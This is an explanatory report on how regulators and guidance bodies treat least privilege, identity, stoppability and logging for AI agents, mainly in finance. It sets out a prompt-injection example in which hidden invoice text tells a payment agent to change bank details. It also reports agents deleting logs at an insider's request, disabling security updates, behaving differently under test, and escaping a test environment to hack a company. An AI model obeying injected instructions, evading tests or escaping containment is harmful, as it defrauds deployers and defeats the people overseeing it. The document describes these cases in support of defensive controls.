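# Least privilege, verified identity, stoppability and record-keeping as regulatory requirements for AI agents

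## AI agents and the four requirements

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carries them out through other programs, with little human direction. Regulators and standards bodies increasingly ask organisations that deploy agents to limit what an agent can reach (least privilege), be able to prove which agent acted and for whom (verified identity), be able to halt an agent and contain the effects of its actions (stoppability), and keep records that let others reconstruct what happened (record-keeping).

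IT departments have applied versions of all four requirements to staff and ordinary software for decades. It is still an open question whether these controls work on software that chooses its own steps, and whether the law already requires them, should require them, or should leave them to good practice.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which produces text in reply to text. The agent can call tools, which are other programs such as a database search or a payment system. It also has memory, which carries notes from one step or task to the next, and credentials, which are the keys, certificates or tokens that other systems accept as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, gives a similar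 list and adds that some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a job.

The parts work in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model an instruction and a list of available tools, and the model returns a request to use one of them. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process until the model's output indicates that it has finished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same cycle of fetching context, processing it and possibly acting. The paper's project excludes systems that only answer from a model's training data or only look up documents to improve an answer.

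A simpler chatbot only produces text, so a wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. A conventional automated script can act on its own, but a programmer has fixed its steps in advance, so the same input normally produces the same result and a tester can check the branches before anyone switches it on. An agent has neither safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding data changes.

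### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, matches each one to a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy) and issues the payment. A software vendor built the agent, and the manufacturer is its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The agent has credentials for the mailbox, the purchase-order database and the payment system.

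Suppose an invoice for £4,200 arrives at 2 a.m., and a company's AI agent finds that the order was for £4,000. A script would probably reject the mismatch, and a chatbot could suggest an explanation if a clerk were there to ask for one. The agent searches the mailbox, finds a message in which a buyer accepted a £200 delivery charge, pays the full amount and stores a note that this supplier charges for delivery. The company bought the agent because it can work out steps like these that nobody programmed, but this flexibility also means the company cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

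Each step in the sequence depends on authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined both terms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They called any entity that receives permissions a "principal" and described it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The payment system authenticates the agent when it accepts the agent's key, then checks the agent's authorisation when it confirms that the holder of this key may pay £4,200 to this supplier.

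The agent gets its authority by delegation, which means a person or another agent passes authority to it. Here the finance director, who is authorized to pay suppliers, has delegated part of that authority to the software. Revocation means withdrawing that authority by cancelling a credential or permission before it expires.

### How a trusted program goes wrong

A payment can be wrong even when authentication and authorisation both succeed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes this kind of failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and Tymshare had given it permission to write in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one customer named the billing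 file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

The compiler had the right to access that file and the customer did not, but the compiler could not indicate whether a request relied on its own authority or the customer's. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its access for a person who lacks it. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody later added a permission, a point that matters for agents. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed the problem for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more.

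The trick takes less knowledge of the system when the target is an AI agent. In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a fraudster emails the manufacturer an invoice and adds, in white type on a white background, that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should update the record and settle all outstanding invoices today. The model receives this line in the same stream of text as its genuine instructions and cannot reliably tell them apart. If the agent complies, it uses the finance director's delegated authority on behalf of a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mailbox-reading agent to download malware. It says only that input filters and similar checks "can partially mitigate" such risks.

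### What each requirement is for

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The principle comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which says that every program and user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from accident or error (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*).

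If whoever installed the invoice agent had let it pay anyone any amount and edit suppliers' bank details, just to avoid permission errors, the white text would have succeeded completely. If the company had limited the agent to approved suppliers, the bank account already on file and the amount of a matching order, the same text would have led only to a refused request, although a false invoice that matched a real order would still get through. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over one minor tool gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

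A programmer can say what access a compiler needs, but it is harder to say what access is necessary for an AI agent. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Verified identity means that the agent has its own identity, which other systems can check and trace to an accountable person or organisation. Companies in a hurry may skip this and let the agent log in as an employee. If the agent then pays a fraudster, the bank's records show that the employee made the payment. If three agents share one key, nobody can tell which of them acted, and a thief who copies the key can act as any of them. The company also cannot cancel a faulty agent's key without cutting off the other two.

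Stoppability is the practical ability to interrupt an agent, withdraw its access and contain or reverse what it has done. Suppose the invoice agent starts mistaking payment reminders for new invoices and pays suppliers twice. Shutting down the program isn't enough, because payments already in the queue still go out, a sub-agent may continue its share of the work, and an access token (a credential that permits certain requests, usually for a limited time) may keep working until it expires or someone revokes it. Money that has already left the account may be hard to recover.

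A company can use human oversight to guard against such errors in two ways. Under human approval, often called human-in-the-loop, someone must approve an action before the agent takes it. Under human monitoring, or human-on-the-loop, someone watches the agent and can step in, but doesn't have to approve each action. Monitoring takes less time, but the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents can act too fast for the people watching them to keep up.

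Record-keeping depends on the audit log, a record of actions, permissions and decisions that others can use to reconstruct events. Suppose an auditor asks six months later why the manufacturer paid £4,200 against an order for £4,000. If a script had handled the invoice, an engineer could find out by running it through the same code again. An agent may give a different answer when rerun, so the company can't explain the payment unless it kept the buyer's message, the model's output and the permissions in force that night. A log is also unreliable if the identities in it are wrong. In the procurement scenario, the attacker acts under the trusted agent's name, so the log looks legitimate and the attack takes longer to discover.

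### Kinds of instrument

The same sentence, "keep a log of what the agent does", can carry a fine or no consequence at all, depending on the document that contains it. In descending order of legal force, the documents are these:

| Instrument | Who issues it | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Penalties under the statute |
| Regulator's rule | A regulator, using powers from a statute | Penalties from the regulator |
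| Supervisory guidance | A regulator, explaining how it reads or examines existing duties | No penalty for departing from the guidance itself, though the same conduct may breach the duty behind it |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing, unless a law, rule or contract refers to the standard |
| Voluntary framework | A public agency or industry group | No direct legal consequence |

Statutes and regulators' rules are binding. The European Union's AI Act counts as a statute here, although EU law calls it a "regulation". The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, makes its own rules. One of them, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA also publishes guidance, such as *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media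 platforms, and *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice.

OAuth is a technical standard for issuing the tokens that let one program act on another system. The six agencies' guidance and NIST's frameworks are voluntary. The guidance uses firm language but ends with a disclaimer that readers should not treat it as legal advice.

Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have often used the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The change comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which directed agencies to replace the term in non-statutory documents while keeping the existing legal definition, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

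### Three views of how to secure the requirements

One view is that existing duties already cover AI agents. A company that must control its payments must do so whether a clerk, a script or an agent makes them. The FCA takes this view and has reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

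Others favour voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. An engineer cannot work out from a general duty to have adequate controls whether a sub-agent needs its own key. The Australian Signals Directorate also observes that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to autonomous software. Guidance can supply the detail, and its publishers can revise it quickly when the technology changes.

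The remaining view is that the requirements belong in binding AI law. Narrow permissions and human approval cost money and slow the agent down, so a company under pressure to save money and time may skip them if nobody can penalise it.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether a general duty is precise enough for a company to build to and for a regulator to enforce before a loss occurs. The second is whether anyone yet knows the right controls well enough to write them into law. In early 2026, NIST was still asking the public how least privilege should apply to an agent. The third is who should answer for a failure, the manufacturer that deployed the invoice agent or the vendor that decided what permissions it would request and what it would log.

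## The case that existing duties already cover agents

The argument for relying on existing duties starts with who is responsible for the result. A bank must carry out its customers' payment instructions correctly. If money goes to the wrong account, the bank has failed, whatever tool it used. The regulator can act without first defining what an agent is, and the bank can't blame its software. This approach is called technology-neutral regulation because the rule sets a result or a standard of care and lets the firm choose its tools.

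A firm also knows its own systems better than a rule-writer does. It can see that an agent drafting internal notes needs little control and one moving customers' money needs a lot. A rulebook for "AI agents" might treat the two alike, and firms could design their software to fall outside its definition of an agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, similarly observes in its November 2026 framework for bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

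Supporters add that statutes take too long. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a June 2026 speech to a technology industry event, the FCA's chief executive said "Legislation will never keep up", as Berchem reports in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. But he accepted that some areas will still need detailed rules.

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, went further in its *Response to call for views* (2025). It urged regulators to work out with firms how existing frameworks apply to agents, and not to introduce new rules or even new guidance. This is unsurprising, since its members would bear the cost of new rules. But it saw merit in asking whether the rules on financial advice can adapt.

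### What the FCA expects of firms

The FCA has made this view its policy. It does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and relies on existing frameworks. It says these mitigate many of the risks, which is a weaker claim than saying they cover everything.

The FCA applied the policy to agents on its page of 24 November 2026. Albu reports that firms and their senior managers are as responsible for a system they bought as for one they built. A firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress. A bank would struggle to show this if it could stop its agent only by phoning the vendor on a weekday.

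The page also covers customers' agents. A firm should work out how it will know when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA addresses these questions of verified identity and delegation through its general duties. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities would follow if they did.

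The FCA has separate guidance for consumers on granting authority to agents. Consumers can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set beforehand, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The regulator has also said that agents need clear limits if consumers are to be protected, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

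The FCA can act only against activities that the law brings within its remit, known as the regulatory perimeter. A business that calls itself a technology provider is still inside the perimeter if its agent gives financial advice, arranges credit or provides payment services. An app may also come within the perimeter after launch, as in Business Quarter's example of a product that starts by presenting financial information and later gains functions that require authorisation. Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way, because somebody added a permission to code that had been correct.

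The FCA leaves the engineering to firms. Its October 2026 collection of good and poor practice gives examples from its supervisory work and from the schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator. The collection is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", a joint exercise with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

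### The duties behind the policy, and where they strain

The fullest defence of the FCA's approach comes from *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned. Sheldon Mills, a departing FCA official, took 140 written submissions on how AI could change retail finance by 2030. He concluded that the overall framework "remains sound" and that respondents wanted help interpreting it rather than a different one. He relied mainly on two sets of duties.

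The Senior Managers Regime makes named people answer for parts of a firm's business. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the area they are responsible for. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the FCA has told firms that this covers "any use of AI" in a senior manager's activity or business area. Jessica Rusu of the FCA said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

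Suppose a bank's payment agent sends money to a fraudster. The FCA needs no rule about agents to ask the executive in charge of payments who gave the agent permission to change account details, whether anyone had tested a way to suspend it, and what the logs show. Mills also argues that in a race to adopt AI, a firm might treat fines as a cost of growth, while an executive who is personally accountable has more reason to slow down.

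The Consumer Duty obliges a firm to avoid foreseeable harm to customers and to give them the information they need. A bank that let an agent move a customer's savings without limits could breach the duty even if every transfer went through correctly.

Mills then tested these duties against five levels of autonomy, defined by the human's role. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant decides after AI has made a recommendation. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared (human approval), and an observer watches while AI acts within set boundaries (human monitoring).

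He found that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well at the first three levels. At the approver level, senior managers find it harder to oversee the process, and firms find it harder to prove that customers understood and consented. He calls the observer level a pressure point for both regimes. The senior manager is still accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. An agent may make thousands of small decisions for a customer who consented once, and the customer may lose money before noticing.

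Other parts of the framework run into problems sooner. UK operational resilience rules require each firm to plan for disruption to its important services, but one firm's plan does little when a model that many firms depend on fails. Mills sees complications here even when AI is only a tool.

His answer is "progressive adaptation, not wholesale replacement". He recommends that the FCA clarify what reasonable steps look like for autonomous systems and develop a trusted framework for agents in finance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) explains that this framework would build on existing foundations rather than create a new regime. It would cover how firms identify agents, how consumers give them limited, revocable authority, and how others trace the agents' actions.

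That list includes much of verified identity, least privilege, revocation and record-keeping. So the strongest official defence of existing duties also finds that the industry lacks shared mechanisms for meeting them. The duties settle who answers for an agent's mistake, but not how a bank should check that a customer's agent has the customer's authority. A&O Shearman says that a firm that can't tell who will bear the loss from a third party's agent will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. The agent then saves the customer little time.

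The FCA welcomed the review and called its own reliance on the two regimes "critical" to keeping pace with change. *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, suggests that firms should not expect a bespoke AI rulebook. The law firm also noted that individuals remain accountable even for model behaviour outside their direct control. This personal accountability is the main deterrent under this view, and it is also why executives want to know what "reasonable steps" means before something goes wrong.

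### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

In the United States, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) took this view on 4 November 2026. It announced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which it calls super intelligence (SI), in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The framework tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. A wrong payment sent by an agent is an operational risk of a kind the bank already has to manage. The bank also need not write a separate statement of how much SI risk it will accept.

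The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to a hypothetical bank agent that sends payments.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the bank permits | A written list of the accounts and systems the agent may use |
| Risk | The consequences of a bad output or action | The largest payment it can send, and whether the bank can get it back |
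| Control | Measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | A person's approval above a set amount |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named owner who receives alerts |
| Resilience | The ability to detect, contain and recover from failure | A tested way to suspend the agent while staff take over |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results, records and internal audits |

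The OCC suggests that banks grade each use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency", meaning how far the bank has handed decisions to the software. Technical sophistication matters less. A model that suggests which suspicious accounts a clerk should look at would rank low, but it would rank higher if it could freeze the accounts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes in more detail what a bank may do. Before deployment, the bank may record what data and systems an agent can reach and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also consider whether an action is reversible, and treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", the set of openings an attacker could use. For consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may test how it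 would detect, contain and suspend a failing agent.

The framework uses "may" throughout. It sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster, although it shows what examiners might ask about. Banks' underlying legal obligations do not change.

The OCC wrote its November framework because of a gap in older guidance. US regulators have for years expected banks to practise model risk management, which means testing a model before use, having it independently challenged and monitoring it for errors afterwards. The April 2026 guidance on that practice, issued by the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13 and by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. A footnote in the November framework confirms that the bulletin's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and says the framework is more applicable to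 those that are.

The guidance leaves out agents, which is a problem for the claim that existing supervision already covers them. A bank with a conventional credit-scoring model can consult guidance written for it. If the bank replaces that model with an agent that gathers documents, decides and sends the offer, the guidance no longer applies, even though the software can now do more harm. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that leaving agents out of a guidance document doesn't exempt them from the duties behind it. But the bank then has to work out for itself which parts of model risk management still make sense. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework states only that certain principles "may be instructive".

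### Older rules that already require the controls

In addition to general duties, some binding financial rules already require one of the four controls. They specify it precisely enough to implement, although they do not mention AI agents.

The clearest rule on least privilege is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 9(4)(c) requires them to limit access to information and computer systems to what is needed for legitimate and approved activities. Article 21 of the technical standards, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, is more specific. It requires a policy that assigns access rights on "need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege principles". Firms must withdraw access promptly when it is no longer necessary and review access rights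 at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

The same standards also cover identity. Article 20 requires firms to identify and authenticate the people and systems that use their information. Article 21 requires them to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to ensure that users can be identified for what they do. A European bank that let three agents share one employee's login would have difficulty showing that it complied with either article.

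DORA was still written with users in mind whose access needs change slowly. A review every six months makes sense for a person who may keep the same job for years, but an agent may need a customer's file for only ten seconds. The duty to withdraw unnecessary access arguably covers that case, but a bank could pass every scheduled review while its agents held permissions they had used only once, months earlier.

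Algorithmic trading is the precedent for stoppability. The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) defines it as trading in which a computer determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention. An AI agent that does this falls within the definition, whatever model it uses. Article 17 of the directive requires firms to have effective systems and risk controls. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues it connects to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible for each order.

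The rule suits failures like the one at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, when faulty software flooded the market with orders. But the kill function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so completed trades stand, and the article does not require the firm to revoke the agent's credentials for other systems. If a trading agent had also emailed clients or moved collateral, cancelling its orders would not undo those actions.

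Record-keeping has the longest history. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to preserve business records for fixed periods. Under paragraph (b)(4), they must keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Paragraph (f) requires electronic systems either to store records in a form that no one can rewrite or erase, or to keep a complete time-stamped audit trail of changes and deletions. Rule 4511 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, sets a default of six years for records under FINRA's own rules that have no other set period.

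If a broker's agent emails a client about a trade, the firm must keep the email just as if an employee had written it. An investigator who wants to know why the agent recommended the trade also needs other records, such as the documents the agent read, the model's intermediate output and the agent's permissions. Rule 17a-4 does not list those records, and a firm could keep every email and order ticket and still be unable to reconstruct the decision.

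These provisions support the view that existing law already applies to agents, but they count against the strongest version of that view, which is that general duties are enough. Lawmakers wrote the kill function rule in response to software placing orders with little human intervention. DORA's standards specify access controls in detail, whereas a general duty to manage risk would have left them to each firm. In both cases, engineers get a usable instruction from a specific rule.

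### Breeden's objection

The main challenge to this view came from a fellow regulator, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central banking forum in Portugal on 30 June, she said that existing "frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes, and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed.

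Payments were one of her examples. Someone who tells an agent to "refill my fridge" may set off purchases from several shops over several weeks. It is unclear how that person securely consents to each purchase, how disputes are settled, or who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing or a fraudster misleads it. A bank's duty to treat its customer well doesn't answer those questions when the shop, the bank and the agent's developer can each blame another.

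Her other example was trading. If many firms' agents respond to the same signal in similar ways, they could all sell at once and deepen a market fall. This could happen even if each firm had limited its agent's access, kept good records and installed a working kill function, so that none had breached a duty. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, and said the Bank was experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's design make herding more likely.

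Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a signal that bespoke AI regulation was needed and a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden herself said, more cautiously, that regulators "must keep asking" whether technology-neutral frameworks remain sufficient. A committee of MPs had also raised concerns in January 2026, saying it was not confident the UK financial system was ready for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*.

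Mills's review, published a week after the speech, is the best reply to Breeden, though he did not write it as one. He agrees that the framework was designed with human decisions in mind and comes under strain as people become less involved, but he denies that it needs replacing. The principle that a firm and its named managers answer for outcomes doesn't depend on a person approving each step, so regulators can keep it and adapt the parts of the framework that do.

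Defenders can also say that there is time to adapt. Seers cites a Cambridge survey that found 52% of finance firms already using agentic AI, but Breeden noted that trading firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks, such as research. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of work by UK regulators, described most practical deployments as assistants and agents that handle bounded tasks once authorised, and called the more autonomous kinds largely theoretical. This argument weakens as new agents are released. By November 2026 the FCA was saying that financial firms were moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, and Breeden had warned that the use of agents in trading could change quickly.

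The reply is convincing for those of her problems that arise inside a single firm. A bank can restrict its agent, give it its own identity, log its actions and build a way to stop it, and the bank's regulator can already penalise failures in those areas. The reply is weaker for payments, where Mills concedes much of her point. His review says that existing payment frameworks assume human approval and do not fit payments that agents carry out.

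The repair there could still be fairly small. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 already let a payer consent to a single payment or a series of them. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might ask two separate questions about authorisation: whether the user gave the agent authority within set limits, such as a £100 budget, and whether each transaction stayed within them. The company that deployed the agent might bear some responsibility for keeping transactions within those limits. Breeden noted that the Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents, so the government already accepts that the present rules need attention.

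Herding is a harder problem because no change to one firm's duties will show a regulator how hundreds of agents behave together. Mills accepts this too, and recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to monitor risks across the system. That is sensible, but it gives the regulator a new job and goes beyond holding the firm responsible for the outcome.

Another limit, unrelated to autonomy, is that nearly all of these duties are specific to finance. The manufacturer with the invoice agent is not a bank, broker or investment firm, so DORA's rule on least privilege and MiFID II's kill function requirement do not apply to it, and no senior manager has to satisfy the FCA that the agent was under control. UK company law does require the manufacturer to keep accounting records sufficient to "show and explain" its transactions, which would cover the £4,200 payment.

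## The case for voluntary guidance written for agents

Any organisation can follow voluntary guidance, including a manufacturer that financial regulation does not cover. The body that publishes the guidance needs no legal power over its readers.

Supporters of voluntary guidance start, as Breeden did, with how agents differ from what older rules were written to cover. A duty to keep adequate controls doesn't specify whether to check an agent's permission once, when the program starts, or again before every action, but guidance can do so in one sentence. The choice matters because an agent that checks only at the start can keep using a permission that someone withdrew an hour ago.

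A statute could settle it too, but a legislature may need years to correct a mistake in one, and expert advice on agents has changed within months. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft included the idea that firms using more and more agents should adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version of 15 October dropped this idea. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should instead recognise that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's, and that the agent may pursue a goal they set in a way they did not expect.

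The two ideas lead to different controls. An employer checks a new recruit's references, watches the probation period and then relaxes, since most people go on behaving as they did. A firm that relaxed with an agent might not notice when an odd input or a new version of the model changed what the agent did. If a legislature had written the employee comparison into law in June, firms would have had to follow it until the law changed, whereas a firm following only the draft could have rewritten its procedure the same week.

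Laws written in response to one incident may also suit the next one poorly. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of several incidents that worried policymakers. An expert named Martin told Scientific American that he was wary of rushing to legislate after every incident. He thought better monitoring and clearer civil liability might address the immediate testing failures.

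### Failures that a general duty does not name

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains the fullest official list of what can go wrong with AI agents. Six cyber agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published it on 1 May 2026. They are from the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document sorts the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

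Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, as when a calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings instead of only its user's. Design and configuration risks come from how engineers put the system together. In one hypothetical case, a company connects its customer-support agent to an outside scheduling tool and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the tool. Because the agent reuses stored permission decisions, requests that need a fresh check go through without one, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

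Behaviour risks arise from how an agent pursues its goal. An agent tasked with keeping a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. In another example, an agent that installs software patches can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider who has no authority to delete logs asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies add that agents may behave differently when tested, which lowers the value of the evidence that a general duty of care would lead a firm to collect.

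Structural risks come from the connections between agents. Two agents may hand an unclear task back and forth until they use up the system's resources, or one agent may invent a fact that the next accepts as true. Accountability risks arise when a result is hard to trace to its cause. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the account and a third sends the money, each with its own partial log, the company may be unable to tell which one made a mistake.

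Excess access and stale permissions are old security problems, and a firm that suffered from them would struggle to argue that its existing duties did not apply. The Australian Signals Directorate itself advises organisations to manage AI security within their established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. The case for new guidance is stronger for behavioural and structural risks, where the harm depends on steps the software chose and conventional checklists do not cover.

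### What the four bodies ask for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy, launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and released version 1.5 on 20 May. In the United States, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NIST's cyber security centre, NCCoE, describes a project on agents' identities. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes another project, which would adapt SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems.

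The table compares the advice of these two bodies with that of the cyber agencies and the FSB. The FSB entries come from its June draft unless marked otherwise.

| Requirement | Six cyber agencies | Singapore's IMDA | NIST | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Minimum access for the task; credentials that expire when the job ends; no agent may change its own privileges | Limits on an agent's tools and data, set before deployment | In the general catalogue; how to apply it to agents is an open question | Minimum permissions for agents and sub-agents; limits on direct access to payment systems |
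| Verified identity | A cryptographic identity for each agent; a register of agents, with access refused to any that is not on it | A unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department | The subject of a concept paper; no guideline yet | A documented identifier for each agent; permissions that change with context |
| Stoppability | Interruption during a task; stopping to ask a person when unsure; rollback | Human approval at important points; a way to take a faulty agent offline | Automatic disabling is an option in the general catalogue; nothing specific to agents | A "kill switch"; in October, set triggers for human approval |
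| Record-keeping | Logs of tool use, decisions and changes in privileges, which agents cannot alter | Logging and monitoring as core parts of an agent | The concept paper asks how to make logs tamper-proof | Audit trails of transactions; records of key intermediate steps |

The four bodies agree most closely on least privilege, which engineers have accepted since 1975, but they apply it differently. Under the cyber agencies' guidance, which is written for engineers, if the invoice agent needs to pay £4,200, it should receive a credential for that payment and lose it afterwards. The FSB's draft focuses more on money. It suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, and that agents reach payment systems only through a person who carries out the payment. A bank could sensibly do both, since a short-lived credential doesn't stop an agent from paying the wrong supplier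 while it is valid.

The cyber agencies' advice on identity helps an organisation establish which agent acted, because each agent signs in with its own key, and IMDA's advice helps it establish who is responsible for that agent. An organisation needs both. It could have a perfect cryptographic record that one of its agents paid a fraudster and still find that no department accepts responsibility for that agent.

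The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to monitor agents' internal processes as well as their inputs and outputs, but it warns that the logs grow very large and are often repetitive and poorly structured. It recommends "storage-efficient logging methods" without saying which records to discard. The Financial Stability Board's draft is more selective. It mentions recording the reasoning at each point where the agent made its own decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including whether the agent judged that it had succeeded. It also suggests watching for an agent that opens more customer records than its task requires, so that the log can help enforce least privilege.

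### Interruption, rollback and the "kill switch"

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber agencies recommend something broader than a kill switch. Some secondary accounts describe the agencies as calling for one, but the phrase does not appear in their text.

While an agent is working, people should be able to watch it live and interrupt it. If the agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should automatically cut its permissions. The agencies want "fail-safe" defaults, meaning that an agent in an uncertain situation stops and refers the matter to a person. Some actions, such as deleting critical records, should wait for human approval, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which ones.

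The agencies also recommend rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version that behaved well. Rollback would not recover money the invoice agent had already sent, so the agencies separately ask for actions that people can reverse. A company that read only "install a kill switch" might buy a button that stops the program and think nothing more was needed.

The phrase does appear in the Financial Stability Board's June draft, where it covers everything from complete shutdown to a gradual handover in which staff take over from the agent. The draft lists it as one of several common forms of human oversight and sets no required speed or test.

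Stephen T, an individual respondent to the consultation, objected to this vagueness. The draft had acknowledged that overriding an agent's actions or putting them right "can be difficult or impossible". He argued that firms should therefore design, measure and test their ability to deactivate important or high-risk agents, with a set time from the decision to full deactivation. He wanted a control that an examiner could check, not just an aspiration. His criticism applies to much of the guidance in the table. "Be able to interrupt the agent" is good advice, but two companies could both claim to follow it even if one needs five seconds and the other needs a day.

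### Turning the advice into a procedure

IMDA's framework comes closest to describing how an organisation should do the work. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists its four dimensions as assessing and bounding the risks, ensuring meaningful human accountability, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end-user responsibility.

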